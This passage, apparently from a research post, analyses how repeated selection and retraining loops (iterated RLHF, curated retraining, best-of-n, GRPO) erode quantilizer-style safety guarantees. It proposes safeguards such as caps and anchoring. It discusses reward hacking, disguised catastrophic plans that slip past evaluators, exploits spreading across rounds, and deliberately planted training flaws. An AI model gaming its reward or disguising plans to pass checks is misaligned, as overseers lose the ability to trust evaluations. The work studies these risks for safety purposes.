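A commenter on Demski's post suggests that each new system should have at most half the previous one's chance of catastrophe, as judged by earlier systems, and that the process should stop when it can't safely improve. At *q* = 0.1, a check must catch 95% to guarantee that halving. A single check that misses everything raises the bound tenfold, while three rounds of halving lower it only eightfold. The commenter also warns that one bad risk evaluation in the chain can itself become a catastrophe.

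Weaker checks can be enough for a short chain. If the starting risk is one in a billion and each check misses 20%, ten rounds at *q* = 0.1 raise the bound to about one in a million, which may be acceptable. Another commenter on the post doubted that anyone needs a method that works at unlimited capability, and preferred one whose failures people can notice and fix before continuing.

With checks, the size of the steps also matters, unlike under the *q*ᵏ law. Ten rounds at *q* = 0.5 select about as strongly as three at *q* = 0.1, a factor of roughly 1,000 in both cases. If every check misses 20%, the three severe rounds can multiply the risk by 8, while the ten mild ones divide it by at least 9,500. This is a good argument for many mild rounds, but only if each of the ten checks finds something new.

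That requirement is demanding because *d* refers to the catastrophic options still in the distribution, all of which got past the earlier checks. If a developer runs the same check twice, the second run misses everything the first missed, so *d* rises to 1. Over *k* rounds, the checks together must miss less than *q*ᵏ of the original catastrophic options, which for six rounds at *q* = 0.1 is less than one in a million.

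These are conditions for a guarantee, and much weaker checks may still lower the actual risk. If the options the evaluator misses are spread evenly through its ranking, selection doesn't make them more likely, and any check that catches some of them helps. The risk is worst when the missed options tend to be the ones the evaluator ranks highest.

### Why selection favours what the check misses

The evaluator may miss a larger share of catastrophic plans in later rounds. Suppose that 95% of catastrophic plans are crude and the evaluator catches all of them, while the other 5% are well disguised and it catches none. In a test on random catastrophic plans, *d* is 0.05, well below *q* = 0.1. After one round, only the disguised catastrophic plans remain, and the same evaluator misses them all. A disguised plan may also score better than an honest one, because hiding a shortcut can make a plan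 look cheaper or faster.

Ordinary testing can easily miss this problem. If a check catches all of 29 randomly chosen harmful examples, a developer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 10% of harms of that kind. But the result is only weak evidence about how often the check misses harms that have already survived selection.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe the same effect in language-model training. In iterative RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers retrain the reward model between rounds. The paper treats the reward model's score as the true utility of a response plus an error. Training favours an increase in either one equally, so it moves the language model towards responses that the reward model overrates. Retraining may correct the error there, but by then the language model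 may have moved on to other responses that the reward model scores inaccurately. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that stronger optimization in general pushes a model towards flaws that its evaluator can't detect.

New feedback can correct some errors more easily than others. *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) predicted that iterated RLHF would reduce "extremal" errors but not "regressional" ones. Extremal errors arise when optimization reaches unfamiliar responses, where the usual relation between score and quality breaks down. New comparisons make those responses familiar. Regressional errors arise because any high score is partly luck. If quality and error are independent bell curves of equal width, half the gain in score from keeping the top-scoring tenth of options is error, even when every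 option is familiar.

### Letting the standard of good work rise

In the discussion of *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Sam Marks suggested asking only for the work of a pretty good biologist while the model's standard rises. Marks sets out the method in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* (2022). A model learns from complete human attempts at a task, each labelled with the reward it earned. It then produces attempts that aim for a reward in, say, the top 5% of those on record. These attempts and their rewards join the record, the model trains on it again, and the reward needed to reach the top 5% rises.

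The improvement depends on information from outside the model. A commenter on Marks's post pointed out that if the model also generated the rewards and the environment's responses, the updates would cancel out on average. The outside information can include human feedback, through a reward model that people keep correcting. Marks hoped that bad behaviour such as deception would appear slowly and hesitantly, so that people could penalize it while it was still rare. Marks warned that without such correction, an agent trained for long enough could come to treat deception as normal and highly rewarded.

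Another commenter doubted that the change would be slow, arguing that a capable model learns how its environment works, so a single success with a faulty reward might change its whole strategy. Marks gave an example of 10,000 recorded episodes, one of which exploits the reward. That episode is one of the 500 in the top 5%, so a model that always copied it would predict the other 499 badly. The commenter replied that one enormous reward might change both the model's whole estimate of which rewards are possible and the target. Marks responded that the target comes from the stored record, regardless of the model's own estimate.

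If Marks is right and each round replaces the whole record, exact selection makes the exploit 20 times as common each round. One episode becomes 20 in the next record, then 400, then 8,000. A reviewer who reads 100 random episodes from each record has an 18% chance of seeing an exploit in the first new record and a 98% chance in the second, where exploits are still only 4% of episodes. Gradual change gives people a good chance to intervene, but only if they recognize the exploit as bad and don't mistake it for excellent work.

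Adam Jermyn, who wrote *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, replied that a continuous path could still end at a dangerous model. But he allowed that such a path might avoid a sudden switch from human-like behaviour to that of a deceptive AI, and thought the proposal seemed better than asking directly for superhuman work. However, people may not get better at checking the work as it improves. A reviewer who finds most of the mistakes of a pretty good biologist may miss most of those made by a biologist far better than any human, so *d* could grow just as the accumulated selection becomes dangerous.

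### What happened when researchers retrained the reward model

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether new feedback reduces overoptimization, in which the reward model's score rises while real quality stalls or falls. They ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter language model. In each round they collected comparisons between the current model's answers to 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model on them, and optimized the language model against it for 6,000 steps. The reward models had 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model instead of people, both to label the comparisons and to measure real quality. They ran nearly all the configurations with eight random seeds.

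Overoptimization shrank over the rounds. In the first round, quality collapsed once the KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200 nats (natural-logarithm units), and the large model's average score fell below zero. By the fourth round, runs that restarted from the original model kept positive scores even at high divergences. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth under every design. The distributions of scores from the two kinds of reward model also separated again whenever the language model's KL divergence from its starting point grew large enough.

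This is encouraging about average quality but has little bearing on rare catastrophes. At 200 nats, the geometric average of the density ratio is about 10⁸⁷, so any quantilizer-style guarantee would be too weak to be useful. The evaluation used 2,000 instructions, and with one answer to each, even a perfect record would be compatible with a harm rate of about one in 700. The large model also supplied both the feedback and the final evaluation, so the experiment couldn't reveal harms that the feedback missed.

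Results depend greatly on how developers use old feedback. Wolf and colleagues got the best results when they trained each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far. Using only the latest comparisons, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, worked less well. This fits the condition on *d*, which assumes that later evaluators still detect everything that earlier ones did. Averaging several reward models helped little at the smaller size, but more with the 160-million-parameter models.

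Gauthier and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulation where the true utility was known. Their policy searched a ten-dimensional space for a single peak over 4,000 rounds, while a small neural network learned to predict the utility from the policy's latest 50 samples. The policy first moved towards the peak and then drifted away, which they call alignment collapse. Storing 500 samples didn't reliably prevent this, but keeping the full history brought the policy close to the peak. A larger network, with 256 units in each hidden layer instead of 32, did too. In this simulation, the loop failed when the network kept too little of the history or was too simple to represent the true utility.

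They also propose a correction that accounts for how the policy's outputs will affect the next reward model. The practical version uses the change in a response's score between two successive reward models. If retraining lowered the score, the earlier model had probably overrated the response, so the correction lowers the score further. They tested this on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, over 500 rounds in which it learned from the best of eight candidate responses. Of 817 comparisons with the standard method, 374 were ties, and the corrected model won 55% of the rest. A version that measured the reward model's errors directly won 63% of its comparisons that weren't ties, but it consulted the simulated human judge while choosing responses, so part of its advantage may come from the extra feedback.

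### Restarting from the base policy

The starting point of each round also mattered greatly in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues. The most reliable method was to restart from the original model each time and optimize it against the newest reward model. When they continued from the previous round's model, it overoptimized again in the second round and didn't recover, with an average real score no higher than zero in rounds three and four. They attribute this partly to lost randomness, which limited what later training could change. As a compromise, they also tried starting each round from a weighted average of the previous round's starting and finishing models. This produced steady improvement, but the runs that had overoptimized most didn't recover.

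If a quantilizer restarts every round from the original base distribution and carries over only the evaluator, *d* no longer needs to be less than *q*. The risk in any round is at most *dc*/*q*, and even if the check is useless, the risk stays within the ordinary limit of *c*/*q*. However, the agent never selects more strongly than one quantilization allows, so later rounds can improve only by ranking the same options better. The reinforcement learning in these experiments had no such cap, only a weak KL penalty, so its success doesn't test this guarantee.

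Demski also expected to restart training often in the early stages, with all the new feedback included, because a partly trained system might misinterpret that feedback. Restarting gives people another chance to correct a bad evaluator before its choices shape the next evaluator, but it can't remove a flaw already in the starting model.

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately built such a flaw. They trained a language model so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", about half its answers were good and mentioned AI, while the rest were poor and didn't mention it. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting pairs, the preferred answer mentioned AI and the rejected one didn't, while the reverse happened in 0.12%. After one round of training, the share of all answers that mentioned AI rose from 19%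 to 100%.

The team then ran five rounds. After each round, they took the best model so far, collected rankings of its answers to 2,560 new prompts, added the rankings to the old data and trained a new reward model. They restarted from the original flawed model every time. The second and third rounds amplified the flaw about as much as the first. It spread more slowly in the fourth round, and the fifth largely suppressed it, but answer quality also improved more slowly.

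When two answers were otherwise similar, the judge, GPT-4.1, chose the one without the keyword 79% of the time. But the training pairs rarely isolated the keyword, because it came with better answers. Once nearly every answer contained it, most new comparisons were between two answers that both had it, so they couldn't show whether it was bad. These comparisons only gradually diluted the early data that had favoured the keyword, which is why the improvement took so long. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether such a strong link between a flaw and quality arises naturally. In their experiment, the keyword spread through three rounds even though the feedback was new in each, because almost none of that feedback compared a good answer containing the keyword with an equally good one without it.

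## What happens when models are retrained on their own selected outputs

Many training loops use the same evaluator in every round. For example, users of an image generator keep the pictures they like, and the next generator learns from those pictures. Similarly, developers sample solutions to a set of problems, train on the ones a program marks correct, and repeat. With exact refits, such a loop would end at the highest proxy utility, but the bell-curve and bit-string results suggest it might settle somewhere worse. Image models have come close to the exact-refit prediction in small experiments. Language models have matched it less closely, partly because their developers intervene when training stalls.

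### Curated retraining

Midjourney, an image generator, shows its users four pictures for each request, and a dataset called JourneyDB contains only pictures that users then chose to enlarge. A model that trains on this dataset learns from an earlier model's selected outputs, even if its developers never meant to run a selection loop. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, give a mathematical account of this process. In each round, the current model *p*ₜ produces *K* candidates. A curator picks one, with probabilities proportional to *e* raised to the power of each candidate's reward, and the next model learns the distribution of the picks exactly:

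$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,H_t(x), \qquad 0 < H_t(x) < K.$$

*H*ₜ(*x*) is *K* times the chance that *x* wins against *K* − 1 random rivals from the same model, so an option becomes more common if its chance of winning is above 1/*K*. One round raises the density ratio by less than a factor of *K*, much like best-of-*K* sampling. With four candidates per round, ten rounds could still raise it by a factor of up to about a million.

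Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of *e*^reward rises in every round, and rises faster when the options differ more in reward. If the best options have some probability at the start, the loop converges to the starting distribution restricted to those options. It therefore reaches the maximum reward, but its outputs stay random if several options tie for the top. With unlimited candidates, *t* rounds give the same result as one round of KL-penalized training with a penalty coefficient of 1/*t*, as in repeated training with a moving reference. Although the paper's title refers to "human preferences", the proof applies to whatever reward the curator uses, including a bad one.

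The team also ran the loop on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In each round, a generator produced 50,000 pictures, the curator kept 2,500, and the generator trained on those. When the reward was the probability that an image classifier gave to "airplane", airplanes dominated the output within ten rounds. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it thought most likely. This reward wasn't designed to favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so their shares of the output became more unequal as the average reward rose. Both runs measured progress towards the maximum and, through the class shares, a loss of randomness. In the second run, the growing inequality between classes was also a side effect that the reward didn't measure.

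### Mixing in reference data

Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, extend this model to curators who disagree with each other and to training data that includes a fixed share *α* from a reference distribution:

$$p_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,p_t H_t + \alpha\,p_{\text{ref}}.$$

They distinguish four regimes, according to whether *K* is finite and whether *α* is zero.

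| Candidates per round | Reference share | Where the loop ends | Effect of a small error in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | None | The starting distribution restricted to the best options | Can replace the final distribution entirely |
| Unlimited | None | The same | The same |
| Finite | Some | One stable distribution if *α* exceeds (*K* − 1)/*K*; below that, convergence is an open question | Stays small above the same threshold |
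| Unlimited | Some | A stable distribution with an explicit formula, under mild conditions | Shrinks to nothing as the error does |

Without mixing, the loop is unstable because a tiny rating error can change every final output. If two equally common options have rewards of 1.00 and 0.99, the loop eventually produces only the first, unless the curator overrates the second by 0.02, which reverses the result. But this takes many rounds. With unlimited candidates, a lead of 0.01 multiplies the leading option's odds by about 1.01 per round, so its share rises from 50% to only 52.5% after ten rounds and takes some 460 rounds to reach 99%.

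Disagreement among curators can also change the outcome. With unlimited candidates, the loop favours options with a higher average of *e*^rating across curators, which Zhao and colleagues call the utility. An option that every curator rates 0 has a utility of 1. If half the curators rate an option 2 and the other half rate it −2, its average rating is also 0, but its utility is about 3.8. The loop therefore moves towards the option that divides curators, much as elite selection moves towards gambles.

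A loop with mixing can be stable and still lose its guarantee. Suppose one option in a million has twice the utility of everything else, *α* is 0.1, and the curator sees unlimited candidates. The option's share of outputs grows by a factor of about 1.8 per round while it is small, reaches 79% after 30 rounds, and then levels off at 80%. The loop has converged and its outputs still vary, but the option's density ratio is about 800,000.

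In the CIFAR-10 experiments, a much larger share of real data had a stronger effect. When about two thirds of the training data was real pictures, the class shares stayed roughly equal, while the average reward rose and then levelled off. This run used an honest curator. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) tested the same dataset with selections that an attacker had corrupted, and found that a limited amount of real data wasn't enough to defend the model.

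### Two rewards in the same loop

A curated loop can also stay random without reference data. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) study such a loop, in which each selection uses one of two fixed rewards, chosen at random. They assume that any option that is not near-best under either reward loses probability in every round, so all the probability moves into the two groups of near-best options. If each group's options score low enough on the other reward, neither group dies out, and each group's share ends up close to how often the curator uses its reward.

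Retraining on a pool of outputs, half selected under each of two rewards, differs from training on the two rewards in alternate rounds. Suppose option A has rewards of 3 and 0, option B has 0 and 3, and option C has 2 and 2. Alternate rounds of KL-penalized training end with the model choosing C, which has the highest total reward. If each round instead uses the pooled selections, C's share falls from the first round, and the model ends up split evenly between A and B.

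Falahati and colleagues describe this as avoiding collapse, and it does prevent the loss of randomness. But every output is now close to the maximum of one reward or the other. If each group's probability rises from one in a million to one half, its density ratio is 500,000. The loop has therefore collapsed for someone relying on a quantilizer's guarantee, even though its outputs remain diverse.

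### Refitting without selection

Researchers also use "model collapse" for a model that gets worse because it trains on its own unselected outputs. Barzilai and Shamir study such a loop in *When Models Don't Collapse*. Each round draws *n* samples from the latest model, adds them to all the earlier data, and refits the model to the whole collection. After 1,000 rounds, about 0.1% of the data is real.

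They prove that the model can nevertheless stay accurate. Under standard smoothness assumptions, its error remains on the order of 1/√*n*, provided *n* grows at least as fast as a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds. Each round adds random error, but the new samples are a shrinking share of the data, so the error from round *t* counts only about 1/*t* as much as the error from the first. Its contribution to the variance therefore shrinks as 1/*t*². The sum of 1/*t*² over all rounds is about 1.64, so most of the total variance comes from the first few rounds.

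With selection, the errors no longer point in random directions. Suppose each round's selected samples average one unit above the current model's average, and the model's spread stays constant. If new data replaces the old, the average rises by 1,000 units in 1,000 rounds. If the data accumulates, the average still rises without limit, but much more slowly. It rises by 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, or about 6.5 units after 1,000 rounds and 8.8 after 10,000.

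Barzilai and Shamir also show that accumulation can fail without selection if the model isn't smooth. In one construction, the real data lies between 0 and 1, and the model family includes a movable spike that becomes extremely narrow when one parameter rises slightly. With *n* = 1,000, the first fit is nearly always within 0.7% of the truth in total variation, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. But the fit puts a probability of roughly 1/(4*n*) between 2 and 3, and in about one case in five, at least one of the next *n* samples falls there. The following fit then places its spike on that sample and becomes badly wrong. Barzilai and Shamir call their constructions artificial and note that neural networks mostly satisfy the smoothness assumptions, at least approximately. In ordinary training, selection is therefore the more likely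 cause of a large and systematic shift.

### The cross-entropy method for language models

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a standard way to train language models by trial and error, runs each prompt several times and makes the runs that beat the group's average more likely. This is impractical when a run changes its surroundings, as it might on a live server. De Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026), in *Follow the Winners*, adapt the cross-entropy method to this setting. Their algorithm works as follows:

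1. Run the current model on new prompts and store the runs in a buffer, which discards the oldest when it is full.
2. Draw a small batch of *C* runs from the buffer and keep the best *K*.
3. Repeat with other batches until there are about 128 winners.
4. Adjust the model to make the winners more likely, with a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model.
5. Return to step 1.

Three features make this gentler than the textbook method. First, the algorithm picks one winner from each batch of five, so only the very best runs count almost five times as much as before, and a median run keeps about 31% of its weight. If it kept the top fifth of the whole buffer instead, every run above the cut would count five times as much and every run below it would be dropped. Second, the buffer dilutes each change with the outputs of earlier models. Third, the model takes a small training step towards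 the winners instead of refitting to them completely.

The buffer delays the model's drift from its starting point but doesn't limit how far it can drift. In the puzzle experiments, the buffer held 2,000 runs. If each step added 256, as the settings imply, new runs had replaced all of the original model's runs after about eight steps. From then on, only the KL penalty used a separate reference model, and its weight was just 0.001.

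A buffer that never discards anything behaves very differently. De Vries and colleagues tested one on a choice between two options that both succeed almost every time. Most comparisons were ties, so selection gave the better option only a tiny advantage, and each new batch made up a smaller share of the data. After 800,000 steps, the model still chose almost at random unless the success rates differed by nearly ten percentage points, and even then it shifted only slightly. The team considered this a defect, but it is also an example of how accumulated data can keep a model near its starting point, at least when the score barely separates the options.

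The method also handles random variation in returns differently from GRPO. GRPO compares average returns, so it doesn't inherently favour risky options. Weighting runs by an exponential of their returns adds half the variance to an option's apparent value, so a standard deviation of 10 adds 50 points. Ranking limits this bias. De Vries and colleagues show that noise moves an option's apparent value towards the threshold for winning, but never past it. If the threshold is 5, a highly variable option that averages 0 can appear to be worth almost 5.

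This can still be enough to cause a bad choice, as Goschin, Weinstein and Littman's quantile results show. In one test, a reliable option averaged 10 points and a highly variable one averaged 0. When the noise was large, keeping one run in four led the model to settle on the variable option. Keeping three in four left it with little tendency to choose the riskier option.

The team then trained small language models on two tasks. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, they trained each version five times and tested it on 128 puzzles. Keeping one or two runs out of five did about as well as GRPO and PPO, an older method that trains a second network to predict returns. In Search-R1, where a model answers questions using a search tool, keeping one run in four gave an accuracy of 35.5% on more than 50,000 questions. The published figures were 33.6% for GRPO and 32.5% for PPO.

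On Sokoban, the mildest version of the algorithm, which kept three runs out of five, reached a success rate of about 40% and then fell to zero. Returns are almost all-or-nothing, so a batch with fewer than three successes fills its remaining places with failures, which the model then learns to imitate. At a 40% success rate, about 37% of the chosen runs are failures, compared with 8% when the algorithm keeps only the best of five. The chosen runs are still better than average, so a model refitted to them exactly would have kept improving. De Vries and colleagues attribute the collapse to the limited number of samples and expect a larger buffer to smooth it out. Mild selection did not prevent this model from collapsing or imitating bad behaviour, but the collapse was a loss of competence that moved the model away from the maximum.

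De Vries and colleagues tested how well the method learns but didn't test its safety. Solving a puzzle or matching a reference answer is almost exactly what the designers wanted, so a higher score meant the model had really improved. These results can't show what the method would do with a score that diverges from what it was meant to measure.

### Repeated best-of-*n* and rejection sampling

Repeated best-of-*n* distillation is the language-model experiment closest to a series of exact refits. When Sessa and colleagues ran it, the reward kept rising and the model moved away from its starting point at a fairly steady rate. They measured a proxy reward and KL divergence, so the results are evidence about whether the process reaches the maximum and whether the guarantee is lost, but not about whether it causes harm.

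How closely each round copies the selected distribution depends on the training objective. Imitating the best-of-*n* samples encourages the model to cover all of them. The reverse objective, which penalizes the model for outputs that best-of-*n* would rarely select, can make it concentrate on a few. On the summarization task with *n* = 8, Sessa and colleagues found that an equal mix of the two matched the selected distribution well when measured by either objective. The mix also raised the reward about as much as the reverse objective alone, while imitation alone raised it less.

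*Faster WIND* (2024) describes the repeated version with a reference model that is a moving average of the trained model. If each update gives 1% of the weight to the current model, the original model's weight in the average falls to half after 69 updates and to less than 0.01% after 1,000.

In rejection sampling, a simpler method, the developer keeps every answer that passes a check and trains on those. If each refit were exact, one round would remove all the wrong answers to the training problems, and further rounds would change nothing because every remaining answer would pass the check. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, ran this process on a 4-billion-parameter model, using 73 counting problems whose answers a program could check. Chaudhry did three training runs with each method and tested the models on 300 new problems, taking each model's most likely answer instead of sampling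 one.

| Training | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| None | 67.3% |
| One round of rejection sampling | 66.9% |
| Three rounds of rejection sampling | 70.1% |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 77.8% |

Real training therefore had a much weaker effect than the exact-refit law suggests, partly because the model had to generalize from 73 problems to new ones. Three rounds with fresh samples from the current model recovered about 30% of GRPO's advantage over a single round. Chaudhry also used GRPO with random rewards to train one model on a slightly larger set of problems. Its accuracy fell to 47.7%, which suggests that selection without information can harm a model as well as make it drift, though a single run is weak evidence.

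*SIFR* (2026) reports that repeatedly fine-tuning image generators on reward-weighted samples fails in practice. One reason it gives is that, as the theory predicts, probability concentrates near the highest rewards until the model's outputs lose their variety. It also notes that training only on good samples gives the model no direct signal to avoid bad ones.

A rising reward doesn't show whether a retraining loop does harm. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites a theoretical result that best-of-*n* over-optimizes an imperfect reward model when *n* is large and the reward model's error is fixed. Repeated selection can run into the same problem, since mild rounds multiply into a large *n*. Researchers need a second measure of quality to detect it, such as the larger reward model that Wolf and colleagues used when they retrained the evaluator between rounds.

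### Falling entropy and the resets that follow

Entropy measures how unpredictable a model's outputs are, and it is zero when the model always gives the same answer. It tends to fall during reinforcement learning of language models.

Exact selection would preserve the variety of correct answers. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another 3% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. Keeping only correct answers raises the first to 91% and the second to 9%, so the first is still ten times as common. But training works from small groups of samples, and in a group of eight the rarer answer is absent 78% of the time and gets no direct credit. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves more generally, for its theoretical model, that a correct answer is more likely to gain probability if it was already common. Similarly, a bit in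 the cross-entropy method locks when a batch happens to contain only one of its values.

A fall in entropy can reinforce itself. *STARE* (2026) analyses GRPO with an approximation that tracks only average entropy. In this approximation, training must give extra weight to part of its signal to stop entropy from falling, and the weight required rises as entropy falls. Standard GRPO keeps the weight fixed, so once entropy starts to drop, the downward pressure on it grows. A large enough weight makes entropy rise again, and this recovery also reinforces itself.

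A model can lose its randomness well before it reaches its maximum reward. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents on long tasks, reports runs in which entropy dropped sharply while the reward was still below the level the agents could eventually reach. When entropy keeps falling and the reward stalls, the method returns to the last version saved before the fall and resumes training with a lower learning rate and a stronger bonus for varied outputs.

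*Scaling Up RL* (2025) deals with the same problem through a KL penalty, which it found more stable than other ways of slowing the loss of entropy. As in ProRL, the developers periodically reset the penalty's reference to a recent version of the model so that the penalty wouldn't stall training. They also restarted the optimizer's internal state. After each reset, the penalty helps preserve randomness by keeping the model close to that version, but it doesn't limit how far the model can move from the original over repeated resets.

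*Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) goes further and lets developers choose a curve along which entropy gradually falls during training. All three methods resemble the variance scaling that let the cross-entropy method keep improving, and they make early convergence just as unreliable a safeguard here.

Before such repairs, training may mostly make existing abilities more reliable. In Chaudhry's experiment, GRPO raised the accuracy of single sampled answers from 42.5% to between 70% and 77%. But with 64 attempts at each of 100 problems, the untrained model solved 98% and the GRPO models about 96%. *ProofOptimizer* (2025), which trains models to shorten mathematical proofs, found a similar pattern. GRPO greatly improved the result of a single attempt but barely improved the best of 32. Expert iteration, a form of repeated selection and retraining,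 did better than GRPO on the best of 32 but worse on single attempts.

On these figures, GRPO made correct answers as a group at most about 1.8 times as likely. That is an average over all correct answers, so it is weak evidence about any particular output, and a guarantee has to cover the rare ones. An output with a probability of one in a million has only a 0.6% chance of appearing at least once in 6,400 attempts. If training had made it 100 times as likely, it would still probably not appear in that many attempts.

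## Safeguards and the conditions under which they work

A guarantee has to come from the selection process itself rather than from a trained model's past behavior, because it has to cover harmful outputs that are too rare to appear in any test. The proposed safeguards limit different quantities, and some limit much less than they appear to.

### Keeping the original base distribution

A designer can build the base distribution once and never refit it. Every choice then has a density ratio of at most 1/*q* relative to it, whatever the ranking and however many choices came before. The drawback is that the agent can improve only if its evaluator does.

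This safeguard fails if the agent's outputs leak into the data that defines the base distribution. Suppose a company rebuilds its model of human writing from the web every year, and people have been posting the agent's best answers there. The new model then learns partly from selected outputs, even though nobody decided to refit it to them. Ferbach and colleagues point out that this has already happened with images. LAION-5B, a huge web dataset for training image generators, contains AI-generated images, and the related LAION-Aesthetics dataset includes some that a reward model helped select.

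The designer can avoid most leaks by using only data from before the agent's release, but that data goes out of date. Newer data can reflect the agent's influence even when people wrote all of it. If traders copy a program's strategy because it made money, their records will show that strategy more often. Some leakage may be tolerable, and the anchoring calculation below gives the limit.

### A cap on total selection

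If refitting is worth the risk, the designer can limit the total selection relative to the original base distribution. Suppose the base risk is one in a million and the designer will tolerate one in a thousand. The density ratio may then rise to 1,000, which is just under 10 bits of selection. With exact refits, this allows three rounds at *q* = 0.1 or nine at *q* = 0.5, since a tenth would raise the ratio to 1,024.

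Anything that makes some outputs more likely uses up part of this allowance, even if nobody thinks of it as selection. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests prompting a language model to write as "a good and extremely capable person". If one in a thousand writers in the base distribution fits that description, the prompt alone can make an output 1,000 times more likely and use up the whole allowance.

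Multiplying the kept fractions gives a valid limit only if every refit is exact. When refits are approximate, the designer can enforce the cap output by output, provided it is possible to calculate an output's probability under both the current model and the original one. Language models allow this. Let *p*(*x*) be the original probability of output *x*, *r*(*x*) its current probability, and *C* the cap:

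1. Draw an output *x* from the current model.
2. Return it with probability *Cp*(*x*)/*r*(*x*), or with certainty if that figure is above 1.
3. Otherwise, discard it and return a fresh draw from the original model.

The first route produces *x* with probability at most *Cp*(*x*), and the fallback adds at most *p*(*x*). The density ratio therefore can't exceed *C* + 1, however badly the refits went. If the current model nearly always gives an answer that has become a million times more likely, a cap of 999 lets that answer through about one time in a thousand. The rest of the time, the agent behaves like the original model, so a cap introduced late wastes most of the earlier training.

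The tolerance in this example applies to a single output. If each output has a one-in-a-thousand risk, 1,000 independent outputs have a total risk of about 63%. Keeping the total near one in a thousand would require each output to be as safe as the base distribution, which rules out any selection.

The cap also depends on the estimate of the base risk. If the true figure is one in 10,000, three rounds at *q* = 0.1 allow a risk of up to 10%. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* said that the guarantee disappears if an action's hidden cost has no upper limit, and someone replied that they doubted useful limits exist. Strictly, the proof needs only a finite average cost under the base distribution, but one extremely costly action can make that average too large for the guarantee to be useful.

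### Anchoring each refit

Anchoring mixes original samples into every refit, which lets the rounds continue indefinitely. It gives a permanent limit only if selected outputs make up a small enough share of the mix. The derivation assumes unlimited samples and exact refits (the population limit).

Let *p* be the original base distribution and *Q*ₖ the agent's output distribution in round *k*. The next base distribution contains a share *w* of selected outputs and a share 1 − *w* of the original:

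$$b_{k+1} = (1-w)\,p + w\,Q_k.$$

Let *M*ₖ be the largest density ratio that any action can have in round *k*, relative to *p*. The mixed distribution then has a ratio of at most (1 − *w*) + *wM*ₖ. Quantilizing it multiplies this by at most 1/*q*, so

$$M_{k+1} = \frac{(1-w) + w\,M_k}{q}.$$

If *w* is less than *q*, the limit settles where *M*ₖ₊₁ equals *M*ₖ:

$$M = \frac{1-w}{q-w}.$$

If *w* is less than *q*, the gap between *M*ₖ and its final value shrinks to *w*/*q* of its previous size each round. Otherwise, *M*ₖ keeps growing until the best options dominate.

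| Selected share (*w*) at *q* = 0.1 | Ratio after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds | Final ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 18 | 19 | 19 |
| 0.09 | 10 | 38 | 80 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 46 | 181 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 10 | 280 | 9.4 million | no limit |
| 1 (no anchoring) | 10 | 100,000 | 10²⁰ | no limit |

The threshold is strict. At *w* = 0.2, four fifths of the data for every refit comes from the original distribution, but an agent with a fixed ranking still ends up choosing the best option every time. This happens even if that option began with a probability of one in a billion, though it takes 27 rounds instead of nine. Once the previous winners make up a fifth of the base distribution, they more than fill its top tenth, and the next selection discards all the original samples. The original samples did so little to restrain Joseph and Bhatnagar's algorithm for the same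 reason, as nine tenths of its samples came from the current model.

Ferbach and colleagues prove a closely related result for a curator who picks one of *K* candidates. They state it as a bound on KL divergence, but their proof bounds every density ratio, which is stronger. With *K* = 1/*q*, their condition becomes *w* < *q*, and their bound for the refitted model is *q* times the final ratio above. To meet this condition, a loop in which users pick one picture out of four would need selected pictures to make up less than a quarter of the training data. Zhao and colleagues later proved that when the reference share is above the same threshold, the loop converges to a unique final distribution. Each round multiplies the distance from that distribution by at most *wK*, which is less than 1 and matches the factor *w*/*q* here.

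The limit on the ratio holds for any ranking, including one that changes every round or comes from an attacker. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies loops in which the model's outputs shift users' tastes, which changes where the loop can settle. It proposes steering that outcome by choosing the reference distribution and the mixing share together. The ratio limit would still hold as tastes change, but a designer who also changes the reference has to account for how much the new one differs from the trusted distribution. If the new reference makes some action five times more likely than before, the final limit is five times as high.

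Anchoring a loop prevents most of the selection that repetition could provide. With exact refits and a fixed ranking, the loop converges to the same distribution as a single quantilization with fraction (*q* − *w*)/(1 − *w*). For *q* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05, that fraction is about 0.053, so endless rounds select no more strongly than keeping the top 5.3% once. Repetition can still help if the evaluator improves between rounds.

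Approximate refits make the threshold stricter. If the fitted model can overstate an option's probability by a factor of up to *e*, the limit exists only when *ew* is less than *q*. At *q* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05, errors of up to a factor of 1.5 raise the final limit from 19 to 57, and errors of up to a factor of 2 remove it. A bell curve that has moved away from the original can overstate some probabilities by more than any fixed factor, so anchoring gives no guarantee unless the designer limits the error in the fit.

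### KL penalties to the original policy

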